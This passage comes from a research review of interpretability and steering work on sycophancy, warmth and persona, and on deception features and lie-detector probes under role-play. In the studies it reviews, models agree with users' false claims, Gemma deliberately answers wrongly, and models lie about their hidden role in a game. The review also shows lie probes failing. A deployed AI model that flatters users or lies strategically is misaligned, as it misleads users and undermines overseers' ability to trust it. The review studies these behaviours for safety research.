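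Ahmad and colleagues argue that most self-repair works like this subtraction. They gave four models statements to judge as true or false, found the one or two neurons in each that accounted for about half of the verdict, and set the signal in those neurons to a series of chosen strengths. A backup that switches on only after a failure should do nothing until the signal falls below some level, while the response of a component that always counteracts the signal in proportion should change linearly with it. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons. Lines fitted to the responses at three strengths predicted the responses at two intermediate strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This is good evidence for a proportional response within the normal range of activity, but it comes from one task with a one-word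 answer.

The evidence from GPT-2 is more mixed. Gong and colleagues' backup heads together directly added 0.57 to the right name's lead over the wrong one in the intact model, and 1.68 after the three main heads were removed. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues looked at the backup heads individually, three had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working, so they are better described as extra main heads. The effect of another grew from 0.05 to 0.31 once the main heads were gone, and one more switched from hurting the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. The label "backup" therefore covers both heads whose effects add to those of the main heads and heads that interact with them.

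The share of self-repair that comes from normalisation is also uncertain. Rushing and Nanda put it at roughly 30%, but they describe this figure in one place as a share of the self-repair and in another as a share of the removed head's direct effect. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. When Gong and colleagues held the normalisation factors fixed, the backup heads' effect still grew about 80% as much. Normalisation is therefore unlikely to explain most self-repair.

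Whole groups of components can also interact strongly. On the GPT-2 name task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads known to perform the task, and the correct name's lead fell by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing the other 118 heads therefore lowers the lead by 1.44 when the 26 are intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the 26 have already been replaced. Because the effect changes sign, the interaction isn't an artefact of the scale used to measure the lead. A researcher who tested the 118 heads only in the intact model would conclude that they help.

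Interactions also make a component's apparent importance depend on whether a test disrupts it in a normal run or restores it in a disrupted one. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted one main head's normal output into a run on a prompt where no name was repeated, the right name's lead rose by 2.58. When they replaced the head's output in a normal run, the lead fell by only 0.29. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that disrupting parts of a normal run cannot recover every member of a group in which any one member is enough. Restoring parts of a disrupted run cannot recover every member of a group that works only when all its members are present. A study that runs only one of these tests can therefore miss important components.

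### Removing random subsets of 16 features

These mechanisms show that effects can fail to add up, but not how large the discrepancy usually is. Ma and colleagues measured this for SAE features. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one token, kept each with a probability of one half and removed the others. They left everything else in the activation unchanged, including the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets per prompt and recorded the model's response to each.

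They then looked for the best sum of single effects, which consists of a constant $\theta_0$ plus one number $\theta_i$ for each feature that is present. The additivity residual is the share of the variance in behaviour that this sum leaves unexplained:

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\min_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(S) - \theta_0 - \sum_{i \in S}\theta_i\big)^2\big]}{\text{Var}\,[g(S)]}$$

A residual of 0.05 means that single effects explain 95% of the variation between subsets. Ma and colleagues estimated the residual by fitting the sum on 256 subsets and measuring its error on the other 128.

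A small residual can hide a large interaction. With only two features, Ma and colleagues' theory gives

$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{I^2}{4m_A^2 + 4m_B^2 + I^2}$$

where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the main effects. In the previous section's invented example of reinforcement, the joint rate was 60% when addition predicted 35%. The residual there is only 0.11. It is 0.21 in the gating example and 0.33 in the redundancy example.

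The main experiments covered Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B, and Llama-3.1 8B on six tasks: copying a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, working out who receives an object, and comparing two numbers. The median residual ranged from 0.015 to 0.082 across the 18 combinations of model and task. Single effects also predicted the order of the unseen subsets well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978.

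Adding a term for every pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996 and improved it in all 18 combinations. The difference matters more for choosing the best subset. Subsets chosen using only single effects fell short of the best available by an average of 2.7% of the range of scores, compared with 0.5% when the prediction included pairs. When Ma and colleagues replaced the 120 pair terms with 120 randomly chosen three-feature terms, the predictions were worse than with pairs in every combination, so extra flexibility does not explain the gain.

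The 0.978 is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, a ranking can be correct even when interactions are large. In the reinforcement example, the best sum of single effects puts all four conditions in the right order, even though the joint effect is far from additive. Second, Ma and colleagues estimated the single effects from hundreds of random subsets, so each is an average over many settings of the other 15 features. A typical one-feature study removes one feature from an intact model, which measures its effect in just one setting. By definition, adding up effects measured that way cannot explain more of the variance than the best sum does, and it will often explain less.

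### Are SAE features special?

Near-additivity might come from the model's later layers rather than from the features. To test this, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 contributions into 16 new vectors, each a mixture of the original features, that span the same space and have the same total. When vectors are selected at random, both sets produce activations with the same average and the same spread in every direction, so any advantage for the SAE features would not come from smaller disturbances.

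The SAE features had a lower median residual than the rotated versions in all 18 combinations. In Mistral's verb agreement task, the residual was 0.022 for SAE features and 0.120 for rotated ones, but in the same model's number comparison task, the two were almost equal, at 0.065 and 0.066. SAE training does not measure how features affect later layers, so the generally lower residuals are evidence that the dictionary finds directions that those layers process somewhat separately.

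The layer matters at least as much. This table gives the median residual for three of the tasks at the earliest and latest layers that Ma and colleagues sampled.

| Task | Gemma-3 4B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | 0.112 → 0.012 | 0.177 → 0.020 | 0.200 → 0.256 |
| Recalling a fact | 0.172 → 0.076 | 0.266 → 0.055 | 0.282 → 0.092 |
| Who receives the object | 0.226 → 0.073 | 0.127 → 0.015 | 0.215 → 0.177 |

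The residual fell at later layers in eight of the nine cases. It did the same for the rotated vectors, so at least part of the trend probably arises because fewer layers remain to combine the features. The decline isn't steady. On Llama's number comparison task, the residual was 0.32 at layer 8, 0.13 at layer 16, 0.06 at layer 21 and 0.21 at layer 27. The main results for Llama come from layer 21, the most additive of these four.

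Reconstruction quality was a poor guide to additivity when Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs for the same layer of Gemma-3 1B. They counted how often the sum of single-feature effects wrongly predicted whether removing a subset of features would raise or lower the score. On three tasks, the correlation between these mistakes and reconstruction error was between −0.11 and −0.01. Their correlation with the additivity residual was between 0.27 and 0.43, but partly because both measures come from the same predictions. The weak correlation with reconstruction error makes sense because the experiment leaves the unreconstructed part of the activation in place. Researchers therefore can't use a good reconstruction score as evidence that feature effects will add.

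### Would the result hold for safety behaviours?

Ma and colleagues used six simple tasks, each with a score that depends on the logits of the next token. But sycophancy and deception usually appear over a whole reply. Each generated token becomes input for the next, so an early change in wording can alter everything that follows. Researchers also often reduce the reply to a rating or a yes-or-no judgement, and effects that add in logits need not add on those scales.

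We would expect the easiest tasks to have the smallest interactions. In Ma and colleagues' results, copying and verb agreement had lower residuals than factual recall in all three main models. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked GPT-2's attention heads in two ways, by disrupting a normal run and by restoring parts of a disrupted one. The two rankings would be identical if there were no interactions. Their correlation was 0.996 for verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word, but 0.51 for the name task when the prompts differed more. In the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the name task was 0.15.

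The size of the intervention matters too. In Gemma-3 1B, removing 20 features instead of 6 raised the residual on number comparison from 0.046 to 0.087, and a persona vector could easily affect more than 20. Removing features takes away only what is already there, while steering can push activations well beyond their normal range. When the same paper added steering vectors instead, single effects predicted the results much less well.

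Researchers often steer at earlier layers too. Bas and Novak, for example, built their vectors at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. At a nearby layer, the number comparison residual was more than twice its value at layer 21.

Ma and colleagues also left out features that are dormant in the intact model, because they selected the 16 features that were most active on each prompt. If a refusal feature becomes active only after the loss of another, as Prakash and colleagues report, these experiments would capture its response only as part of the effect of removing the others. An experiment on safety behaviours would need to include such features deliberately, for instance by checking which ones become active after each removal and then removing those too.

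## How does sycophancy depend on agreeableness, warmth and persona?

Psychologists describe agreeable people as trusting, cooperative and keen to avoid conflict, so a model playing an agreeable character might also be more sycophantic. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, tested this in 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They wrote 275 personas, such as a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing manufacturers and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Each model answered a 40-item personality questionnaire as each persona, which gave the persona an agreeableness score from 0 to 1. The model then played the persona while responding to 4,950 prompts. In each prompt, a user states an opinion, such as that schools should abolish grades, and asks the model to agree.

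### More agreeable personas, but less agreement than with no persona

In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user more. The correlation ranged from −0.48 in GPT-OSS 20B to 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B. But in all of those nine models, the average persona agreed with the user less than the model did without one. The table gives agreement scores for five models, with partial agreement counted as half.

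| Model | Correlation | No persona | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 36% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 12% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 46% | 24.6% | 32.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 37% | 61.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 39% | 41.0% | 39.5% |

Both results can be true because the correlation only compares personas with one another. In Llama, nearly every persona lowers agreement, and the more agreeable ones lower it less. Shah and colleagues' fitted line for Llama predicts a score of 24% for a persona with the highest possible agreeableness, which is below the 36% Llama scores with no persona.

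One likely reason for the drop is that characters have their own opinions. A private equity partner who rejects a user's view on wealth may simply disagree with it. The prompts concern matters of opinion, and the study has no condition in which each persona gives its view before hearing the user's, so the scores can't distinguish flattery from sincere agreement. This could also affect the correlation, since agreeable personas might share more of the opinions in the prompts.

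The size of a correlation is also a poor guide to the size of the effect. In GPT-OSS, the more and less agreeable halves of the personas differ by only 1.5 points. In Llama, the correlation between the personas' ranks is 0.58, much lower than the linear correlation of 0.87. The less agreeable half scores close to zero, so the order within it is probably mostly noise, and the most agreeable personas may account for much of the linear fit. GPT-OSS is the only clear exception among the four models without a positive correlation. The other three could hardly have shown one, because Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with everything, and Gemma 3 1B and Yi 6B gave the personas similar agreeableness scores.

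The paper's abstract reports a largest effect size of 2.33 standard deviations, for SmolLM3 3B, but the results table gives 0.46 for that model. The largest value in the table is 1.28, for OLMo. The scoring is also crude. The models had to begin each reply with a phrase such as "AGREE because", and a program searched for the keyword. The program gave "partially agree" and "partially disagree" the same score and dropped replies with no keyword. The main text refers to a check against human labels, but the appendix it cites contains only the scoring rules.

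Even with perfect scoring, the correlation wouldn't show that two internal features interact. A persona prompt can change the model's tone, opinions, vocabulary and apparent expertise together, and the study did not measure or steer any internal features. Shah and colleagues propose a score that multiplies each persona's change in sycophancy by one plus its agreeableness. The score includes this multiplication by definition, so it doesn't test whether the model combines the two that way.

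In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more agreeable (r = 0.47) and more empathetic (r = 0.32). These ratings could be correlated because people read the same polite phrases as signs of all three traits.

### Steering with roles and emotions

Steering gives causal evidence. Besides the targeted sycophancy vector described earlier, Kelkar and colleagues tested vectors for general roles. Each is the difference between the model's average activations when it plays a role and when it acts as its usual assistant. These vectors were not designed to target sycophancy, although Kelkar and colleagues used sycophancy questions to choose the steering strength.

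Adding the Skeptic, Judge or Devil's Advocate vector lowered the log-odds of the sycophantic answer in both models. On average, the reduction was 68% as large as the targeted vector's in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as large in Qwen 3 32B. Qwen did not simply become contrarian, since it still judged all eight true and eight false factual claims correctly when steered with either the Skeptic or the Judge vector. The evidence that the roles themselves matter is stronger for Gemma, where the three vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors, compared with 1.0 to 1.7 in Qwen.

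The vectors for accommodating roles (Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator) hardly raised sycophancy in Gemma, though they should have if all the roles worked through a single agreeableness dimension. Qwen was a poor test of this because it already chose the sycophantic answer 84% of the time. The Scientist and Contrarian vectors reduced sycophancy in Gemma only when added and in Qwen only when subtracted, so a role's name does not reliably predict its effect.

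The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the targeted vector, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17. Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge that they could still act on the same later computation. Adding a role vector and the targeted vector together would help to settle this by showing whether the two are redundant. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), by contrast, reports finding no working direction for giving in when a user pushes back.

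Researchers have also steered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors for emotions. Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vector made the model more sycophantic, while subtracting them made it less sycophantic but harsher. For example, one user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely attributed this to coincidence. With the "loving" vector added, it suggested that the user might have extraordinary intuition. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the claim more bluntly.

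The change in harshness is a cross-effect. Adding the "angry" or "afraid" vector raised harshness but had mixed effects on sycophancy, so harshness isn't simply the opposite of sycophancy. *The geometry of yes*, a follow-up study of Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, found that adding positive emotion vectors raised sycophancy in both models, but subtracting them made only Qwen harsher.

The follow-up also tested whether approval-seeking explains the effect. Its compliance vector was the average of vectors for approval-seeking, validation-seeking and people-pleasing, and had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the positive-emotion vector. Adding the compliance vector raised sycophancy from about 20% to 80% in Qwen and from 17% to 62% in Gemma. When the researchers removed the component it shared with positive emotion, the remaining vector lowered sycophancy while replies stayed warm. In Qwen,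 though, the rate fell only to about 18%, so it is safer to conclude that the vector stopped raising sycophancy than that it became a useful remedy. The positive-emotion vector still raised sycophancy after the researchers removed the component it shared with compliance.

### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

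On average, the warm models made errors 7.43 percentage points more often than the originals. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but the averages for the four tasks run from 4.9 to 8.6, so the higher figures must describe particular models or conditions. When users stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points.

The controls make warmth a plausible cause of the errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, concise replies, and their error rates changed by −13 to +3 points. The warm models also gave shorter answers, but a gap of 6.99 points remained after adjusting for length. Using a system prompt to ask the original models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect. All but the smallest warm model kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a general loss of ability is unlikely to explain the errors.

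The effect of warmth training also depended on what the user said. The gap was 7.43 points for plain questions, 11.9 when the user expressed sadness, and 5.24 when the user expressed admiration for the model. The interaction between warmth training and sadness was therefore about 4.5 points, the difference between the first two gaps.

This is probably not just a result of measuring errors in percentages. Warmth training had an average effect of 0.43 in log-odds. A constant effect of that size can raise an error rate by at most 10.6 percentage points, which happens when the rate is near 50%. The gap for sad users is larger than that.

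However, this interaction is between a training method and a sentence in the prompt. Training on warm replies can change many features at once, and the researchers' definition of warmth includes validating language, which is close to sycophancy. The result is compatible with a warmth feature whose effect is larger when a sadness feature is active, but nobody has identified and steered such a pair in these models.

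### Agreement and praise are different behaviours

So far, "sycophancy" has covered both flattering users and agreeing with their mistakes. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. It uses arithmetic and simple factual questions that the model can already answer, in which the user suggests a right or wrong answer. The paper defines sycophantic agreement as agreeing with a wrong answer and genuine agreement as agreeing with a right one. It treats exaggerated praise of the user as a third behaviour, which can occur in either case.

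Vennemeyer and colleagues built a vector for each behaviour by subtracting averages. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25, the cosine was about 0.07. The praise direction was nearly perpendicular to both throughout. They then steered with each vector at every layer. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the target behaviour and in whichever other behaviour changed most.

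| Model | Vector | Target behaviour | Largest side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-30B | Genuine agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Genuine agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

Floor and ceiling effects make these figures weaker evidence than they appear for separating sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. Without steering, the model agreed with every right answer and almost no wrong ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues added the sycophantic agreement vector and subtracted the genuine agreement vector. Suppose both vectors represented agreement with the user. Adding one would increase agreement with wrong answers, but agreement with right answers was already at its maximum and could not rise. Subtracting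 the other would reduce agreement with right answers, but agreement with wrong answers was already near zero and could barely fall. A single agreement direction could therefore produce the same pattern of large target effects and small side effects.

The evidence that praise and agreement are separate is more convincing. A general sycophancy vector should increase both praise and agreement with wrong answers, and both had room to rise. In Qwen, each vector barely changed the other behaviour. In Llama, a side effect of almost eight points suggests that the separation is less complete.

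Harder tests also give some support for separating sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. On questions about common misconceptions, Qwen agreed with the user's misinformation 49.8% of the time before steering, so this rate had room to rise or fall. The sycophantic agreement vector changed its target behaviour 4.5 times as much as any other behaviour. But only 6.2% of the unsteered replies agreed with a true claim, so genuine agreement may have had little room to fall. In five-turn conversations where the user keeps pressing a false belief, the sycophantic agreement vector made Qwen give in 0.26 turns earlier, while the genuine agreement vector changed the timing by only 0.02 turns. However, the number of times Qwen switched sides rose by similar amounts under both vectors (0.14 and 0.10).

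*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports a similar contrast with a single vector. As the steering strength rose from 1 to 2, sycophantic agreement fell from 33% to 9%, while agreement with correct facts fell only from 78% to 72%. The vector overlapped almost equally with the subspaces for the two kinds of agreement, so its angle doesn't explain the difference. Gating could produce this pattern, but so could a constant push. Suppose the vector subtracts 3 from the log-odds of agreeing. If the log-odds start at 1 for a doubtful opinion and 4 for a well-known fact, agreement falls from 73% to 12% on the opinion but only from 98% to 73% on the fact.

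Whether different kinds of sycophancy share a direction also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. Their directions were the same or very similar in Gemma-3-12B but closer to perpendicular in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering with a separate vector for each kind reduced sycophancy more effectively than steering with one combined vector.

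Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, looked for different motives behind the same agreement. They put a Gemma 2 model in 948 situations involving social pressure, with system prompts that made it warm, eager for approval or afraid of conflict. A judge that saw only the replies identified the condition 57.8% of the time, while a linear probe on the activations was always right from layer 14 onwards. The probe could partly be detecting the system prompt, but probes trained on situations without those prompts were still 96.7% accurate.

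The three conditions also shared a dominant direction. Adding a few directions for the approval-seeking condition to a neutral run reproduced 98% of that condition's effect on behaviour, but removing the same directions from an approval-seeking run changed little. Jain and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. However, they removed the directions from only the last token at one layer, so later layers could also have recovered the information from earlier tokens.

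### Shared cause, overlapping directions or gating?

Warmth, agreeableness and sycophancy may go together for at least three reasons. They may share a cause, such as a persona prompt that activates separate features for warm language and for agreement. Their vectors may overlap, so that steering with one also adds some of the others. Or a feature for agreeing with the user may have more effect when a warmth feature is active.

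A shared cause is enough to explain Shah and colleagues' correlation, and it would also fit the results of warmth training, which could strengthen several features together. The best evidence for overlap comes from *The geometry of yes*, where the compliance vector stopped raising sycophancy once it lost the component it shared with positive emotion. Agreeableness may not be the trait that overlaps most with sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2025), the sycophancy vectors of several small models lay closest to extraversion, although that paper only planned the steering tests. Gating has the least direct support, since the clearest interaction so far is between warmth training and sad messages.

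Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, come closest to the experiment we would need. They tested subtracting a sycophancy vector, adding a warmth vector, and doing both at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B Chat. The scores are percentages.

| Outcome | No steering | Less sycophancy | More warmth | Both | Addition predicts | Interaction |
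|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 85.0 | 46.0 | 84.5 | 51.5 | 45.5 | +6.0 |
| Warmth | 61.5 | 26.5 | 66.0 | 30.0 | 31.0 | −1.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered warmth by 35 points. The effects of the sycophancy and warmth vectors on warmth were almost perfectly additive, as we would expect if their directions overlap. Adding the warmth vector did not change sycophancy at its 85% baseline, but raised it by 5.5 points once the sycophancy vector had been subtracted. This difference could be a real interaction or a ceiling effect.

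The interaction could also be noise. All the scores are multiples of half a point, as they would be with 200 questions. If each condition had that many independent answers, the interaction's standard error would be about 6 points. The warmth vector was also weak, raising warmth itself by only 4.5 points.

Ogasawara and colleagues then converted the activations to coordinates in which each vector has its own axis. When they applied both vectors in these coordinates, warmth rose from 30 to 42 and the sycophancy score did not change. But adding a fixed amount along one of these axes and converting back is mathematically the same as adding the original vector. The gain therefore probably comes from different steering strengths, and it is not evidence that overlap had caused the loss of warmth.

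A better two-by-two experiment would use a strong warmth vector and a vector for agreeing with false claims. Researchers would first subtract from the warmth vector its component along the agreement vector. They would then run the same questions with neither vector, each alone and both, and measure the log-odds of agreeing with a false claim. They would also run the original warmth vector alone. In their simplest forms, the three explanations predict different results:

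| Explanation | Original warmth vector alone | Warmth vector without the overlap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | No effect on agreement | No effect | None |
| Overlapping directions | More agreement | No effect | None |
| Gating | Depends on how active the agreement feature already is | More effect when the agreement vector is added | Positive |

Removing the overlap matters because two overlapping vectors push the model further in the same direction. If agreement rises faster at higher doses, warmth and agreement would seem to interact even if warmth had no special role. Researchers should also record how active the agreement feature is when they add warmth. If warmth raises that activity even when the vectors don't overlap, it acts through the agreement feature, which none of the simple explanations covers.

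The model should agree on about 50% of the questions at baseline, so that agreement can rise or fall. The questions should also include true claims, to show whether warmth makes the model more willing to accept errors or just more likely to say yes. Adding random vectors of the same length in place of the warmth vector would show how much of the interaction comes from general disturbance. Near 50% agreement, an interaction estimated from $n$ independent replies per condition has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Detecting a 6-point interaction at three standard errors would take about 2,500 replies in each of the four conditions, or fewer if replies to the same question are similar across conditions.

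## Does the role a model is playing change what its deception features do?

When a model is playing a role, deception is harder to define than agreement. A persona prompt can change how often a model agrees with the user, but what counts as agreement stays clear. If a researcher tells a model to play a con artist and it says something false, the model may be lying, acting or obeying the prompt, and a feature labelled "deception" could represent any of the three.

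### Lying, acting a liar and obeying an instruction

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, and argues that many standard tests do not clearly contain it. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who is hiding a security incident, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also narrated its character's rigid posture and steady voice. When the researchers told the model after MASK scenarios that it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Gemini again. The false answer may have been part of a story rather than an attempt to deceive the user.

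Other false answers look more like obedience. In one test, a user says that the right answer to a multiple-choice question will help them build a bioweapon, and tells the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. A model trying to deceive the user would have no reason to add that explanation.

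A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They suggest that the first prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case the false claim was not a lie.

The words of an answer may not reveal whether it is deceptive. In an example from *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a salesperson AI in two conversations gives the same prewritten answer about whether a T-shirt is made of cotton. The answer is honest in one conversation and deceptive in the other only because the system prompts differ.

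### What lie detectors respond to

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested how role-play affects probes that detect lies. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant, even when it fits the character. Their dataset has 8,916 answers from three models. Half are true answers from the default assistant, and half are false answers from 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

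A probe could do well on this dataset just by detecting the persona prompt, because only the false answers follow one. So the researchers also placed both answers after the same persona prompt. The scores below, for Llama 3.3 70B, give the probability that a probe ranks a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one. Chance is 0.5, and a lower score means the probe tends to rank false answers as more truthful than true ones.

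| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Obedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated under orders to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Short role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict supplied facts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, including orders to answer falsely | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

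The last column comes from questions where the true answer breaks an instruction and the false one follows it. For example, the model is told to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the true answer is "(13)" while the false one is "[11]". The four older probes in the table all tended to rate the false answer as more truthful. Under a persona prompt, the false answer is also the one that follows the instruction, so a probe that partly detects instruction-following will make the same mistake.

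Obedience cannot be the whole explanation, because the probe in the fourth row did worst on that test and still performed well on the personas. The new probe's perfect score is unsurprising, since its training data included false answers that followed instructions. Its result on the personas is better evidence, because they were not in its training data.

These experiments show that a direction that seems to detect lying in one context can mostly track something else in another. They only read the model's activations, so they don't show whether role-play changes the effect of steering with that direction.

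### Claims of experience in Llama 3.3 70B

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, did steer such features. They prompted Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focus and to keep feeding its output back into its input. They then asked whether it was subjectively conscious at that moment and told it to answer honestly.

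The experiment changed SAE features before the model answered, including ones labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "the assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". The first part varied six features one at a time, from −0.6 (suppression) to +0.6 (amplification), with ten runs at each setting. Suppressing any of the six made the model claim consciousness almost every time, and amplifying one made such claims much rarer. The second part changed two to four randomly chosen features together, at strengths between 0.4 and 0.6 in either direction. The table gives the share of replies that claimed experience.

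| Prompt before the question | Features suppressed | Features amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Focus on your own focus | 96% | 16% |
| Write a history of the Roman Empire | 0% | 0% |
| Generate ideas about consciousness | 0% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Berg and colleagues say that these features gate the claims of experience, so steering them controls whether the claims appear. They also argue that this happens only with the self-referential prompt. If so, the prompt controls whether steering the features affects the claims. On the probability scale, prompt and steering clearly interact, since the gap between suppression and amplification is 80 percentage points with the self-referential prompt and zero with the others.

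The zeros are weak evidence that steering had no effect after the other prompts, though. Moving from 16% to 96% is a shift of 4.8 in log-odds. If steering caused the same shift after every prompt, but the control prompts made claims of experience very unlikely, the rate might be 0.02% under amplification and 2% under suppression. Each control condition had only 20 runs, and at a 2% rate, 20 runs would produce no claims about two-thirds of the time. The Dark Triad study had a similar problem with its deception scores, which stayed at the bottom of the scale. Measuring the model's probability of answering "yes" after the control prompts would show whether steering changed it.

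Berg and colleagues ran the same steering on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The model gave truthful answers 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% with them amplified. They suggest that the features may represent honesty in general. But they give no score for the unsteered model, so the difference may come from suppression making the model more truthful or from amplification making it less truthful. The judge also had to label each answer truthful or deceptive, so an honest mistake counted as deception.

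### Rival readings of the experience claims

Berg and colleagues argue that if the model were role-playing when it claimed to have experiences, amplifying role-play features should have produced more of these claims. It produced fewer, so they suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it denies having experiences. They do not conclude that the model is conscious, and the experiment cannot settle this.

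Another possibility is that amplifying a deception feature simply makes deception a topic of the reply. With the features amplified, the model described itself in one reply as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness", and in another it called its own words a fabrication. A model talking about illusions is likely to deny being conscious, so steering could change the answer without making the model any more or less honest.

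Suppressing the deception features might also weaken the training that teaches models to deny being conscious. To check whether it weakens safety training in general, the researchers tried the same steering on requests for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. Average scores under suppression stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, so it did not unlock forbidden content in general. But training a model to deny consciousness may not depend on the same features as training it to avoid toxic language. Amplifying the deception features did have some effect in these tests, raising the toxicity score from 1.00 to 2.05.

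A commenter on the LessWrong post *claude and performative uncertainty* quotes another suggestion, that steering may put the model in a different belief state. The model might then say "yes" because its representation of itself has changed, much as Gemini's seemed to when Smith and colleagues told it that it was Qwen. Berg and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the model is imitating human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play.

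The published controls change the prompt or the topic but always steer the same group of features, so they do not show how much of the effect is specific to deception and role-play. Steering unrelated features at the same strength would help narrow down the possible explanations.

### A lie that survived suppression

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) steered deception features in the same model while it played a game. The model is secretly the leader of the Slugs and wins if the other players elect it. Just before the vote, they demand to know whether it is a Snail or a Slug. In a similar version with political parties, all 38 models tested lied at least once.

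The researchers then adjusted more than 100 features in Llama 3.3 70B, including ones with labels about deception, lying and hidden agendas. Turning down the deception features, even to the lowest setting of −1, never stopped the model from claiming to be a Snail. The steering tool did work on simpler topics. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

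One of the features that failed was "tactical deception and misdirection methods", which has the same label as one that Berg and colleagues used. Both teams used features from the interpretability company Goodfire, so it is probably the same feature. Suppressing it raised the rate of consciousness claims to nearly 100% in Berg and colleagues' study but did not stop the model from lying in the other. The two studies measured different behaviours, so the different results don't show that the feature's effect depends on the model's role.

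The model may also have been so likely to lie that steering had no visible effect. If the log-odds of lying start at 8, the model lies 99.97% of the time. Subtracting 4.8, the full gap between amplification and suppression in Berg and colleagues' experiment, would still leave it lying 96% of the time, and that drop would not show up in a few trials. One of DeLeeuw and colleagues' exceptions fits this explanation. Turning up a feature for "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it was otherwise honest, so steering had more room to change the rate of lying.

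In another exception, suppressing three features at once occasionally stopped the lie. The features may be redundant, with each able to sustain the lie when the others are suppressed. But suppressing them also made the text much less coherent, so the lie may have stopped because the model could no longer write a sensible reply. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report the results of suppressing each pair of these features.

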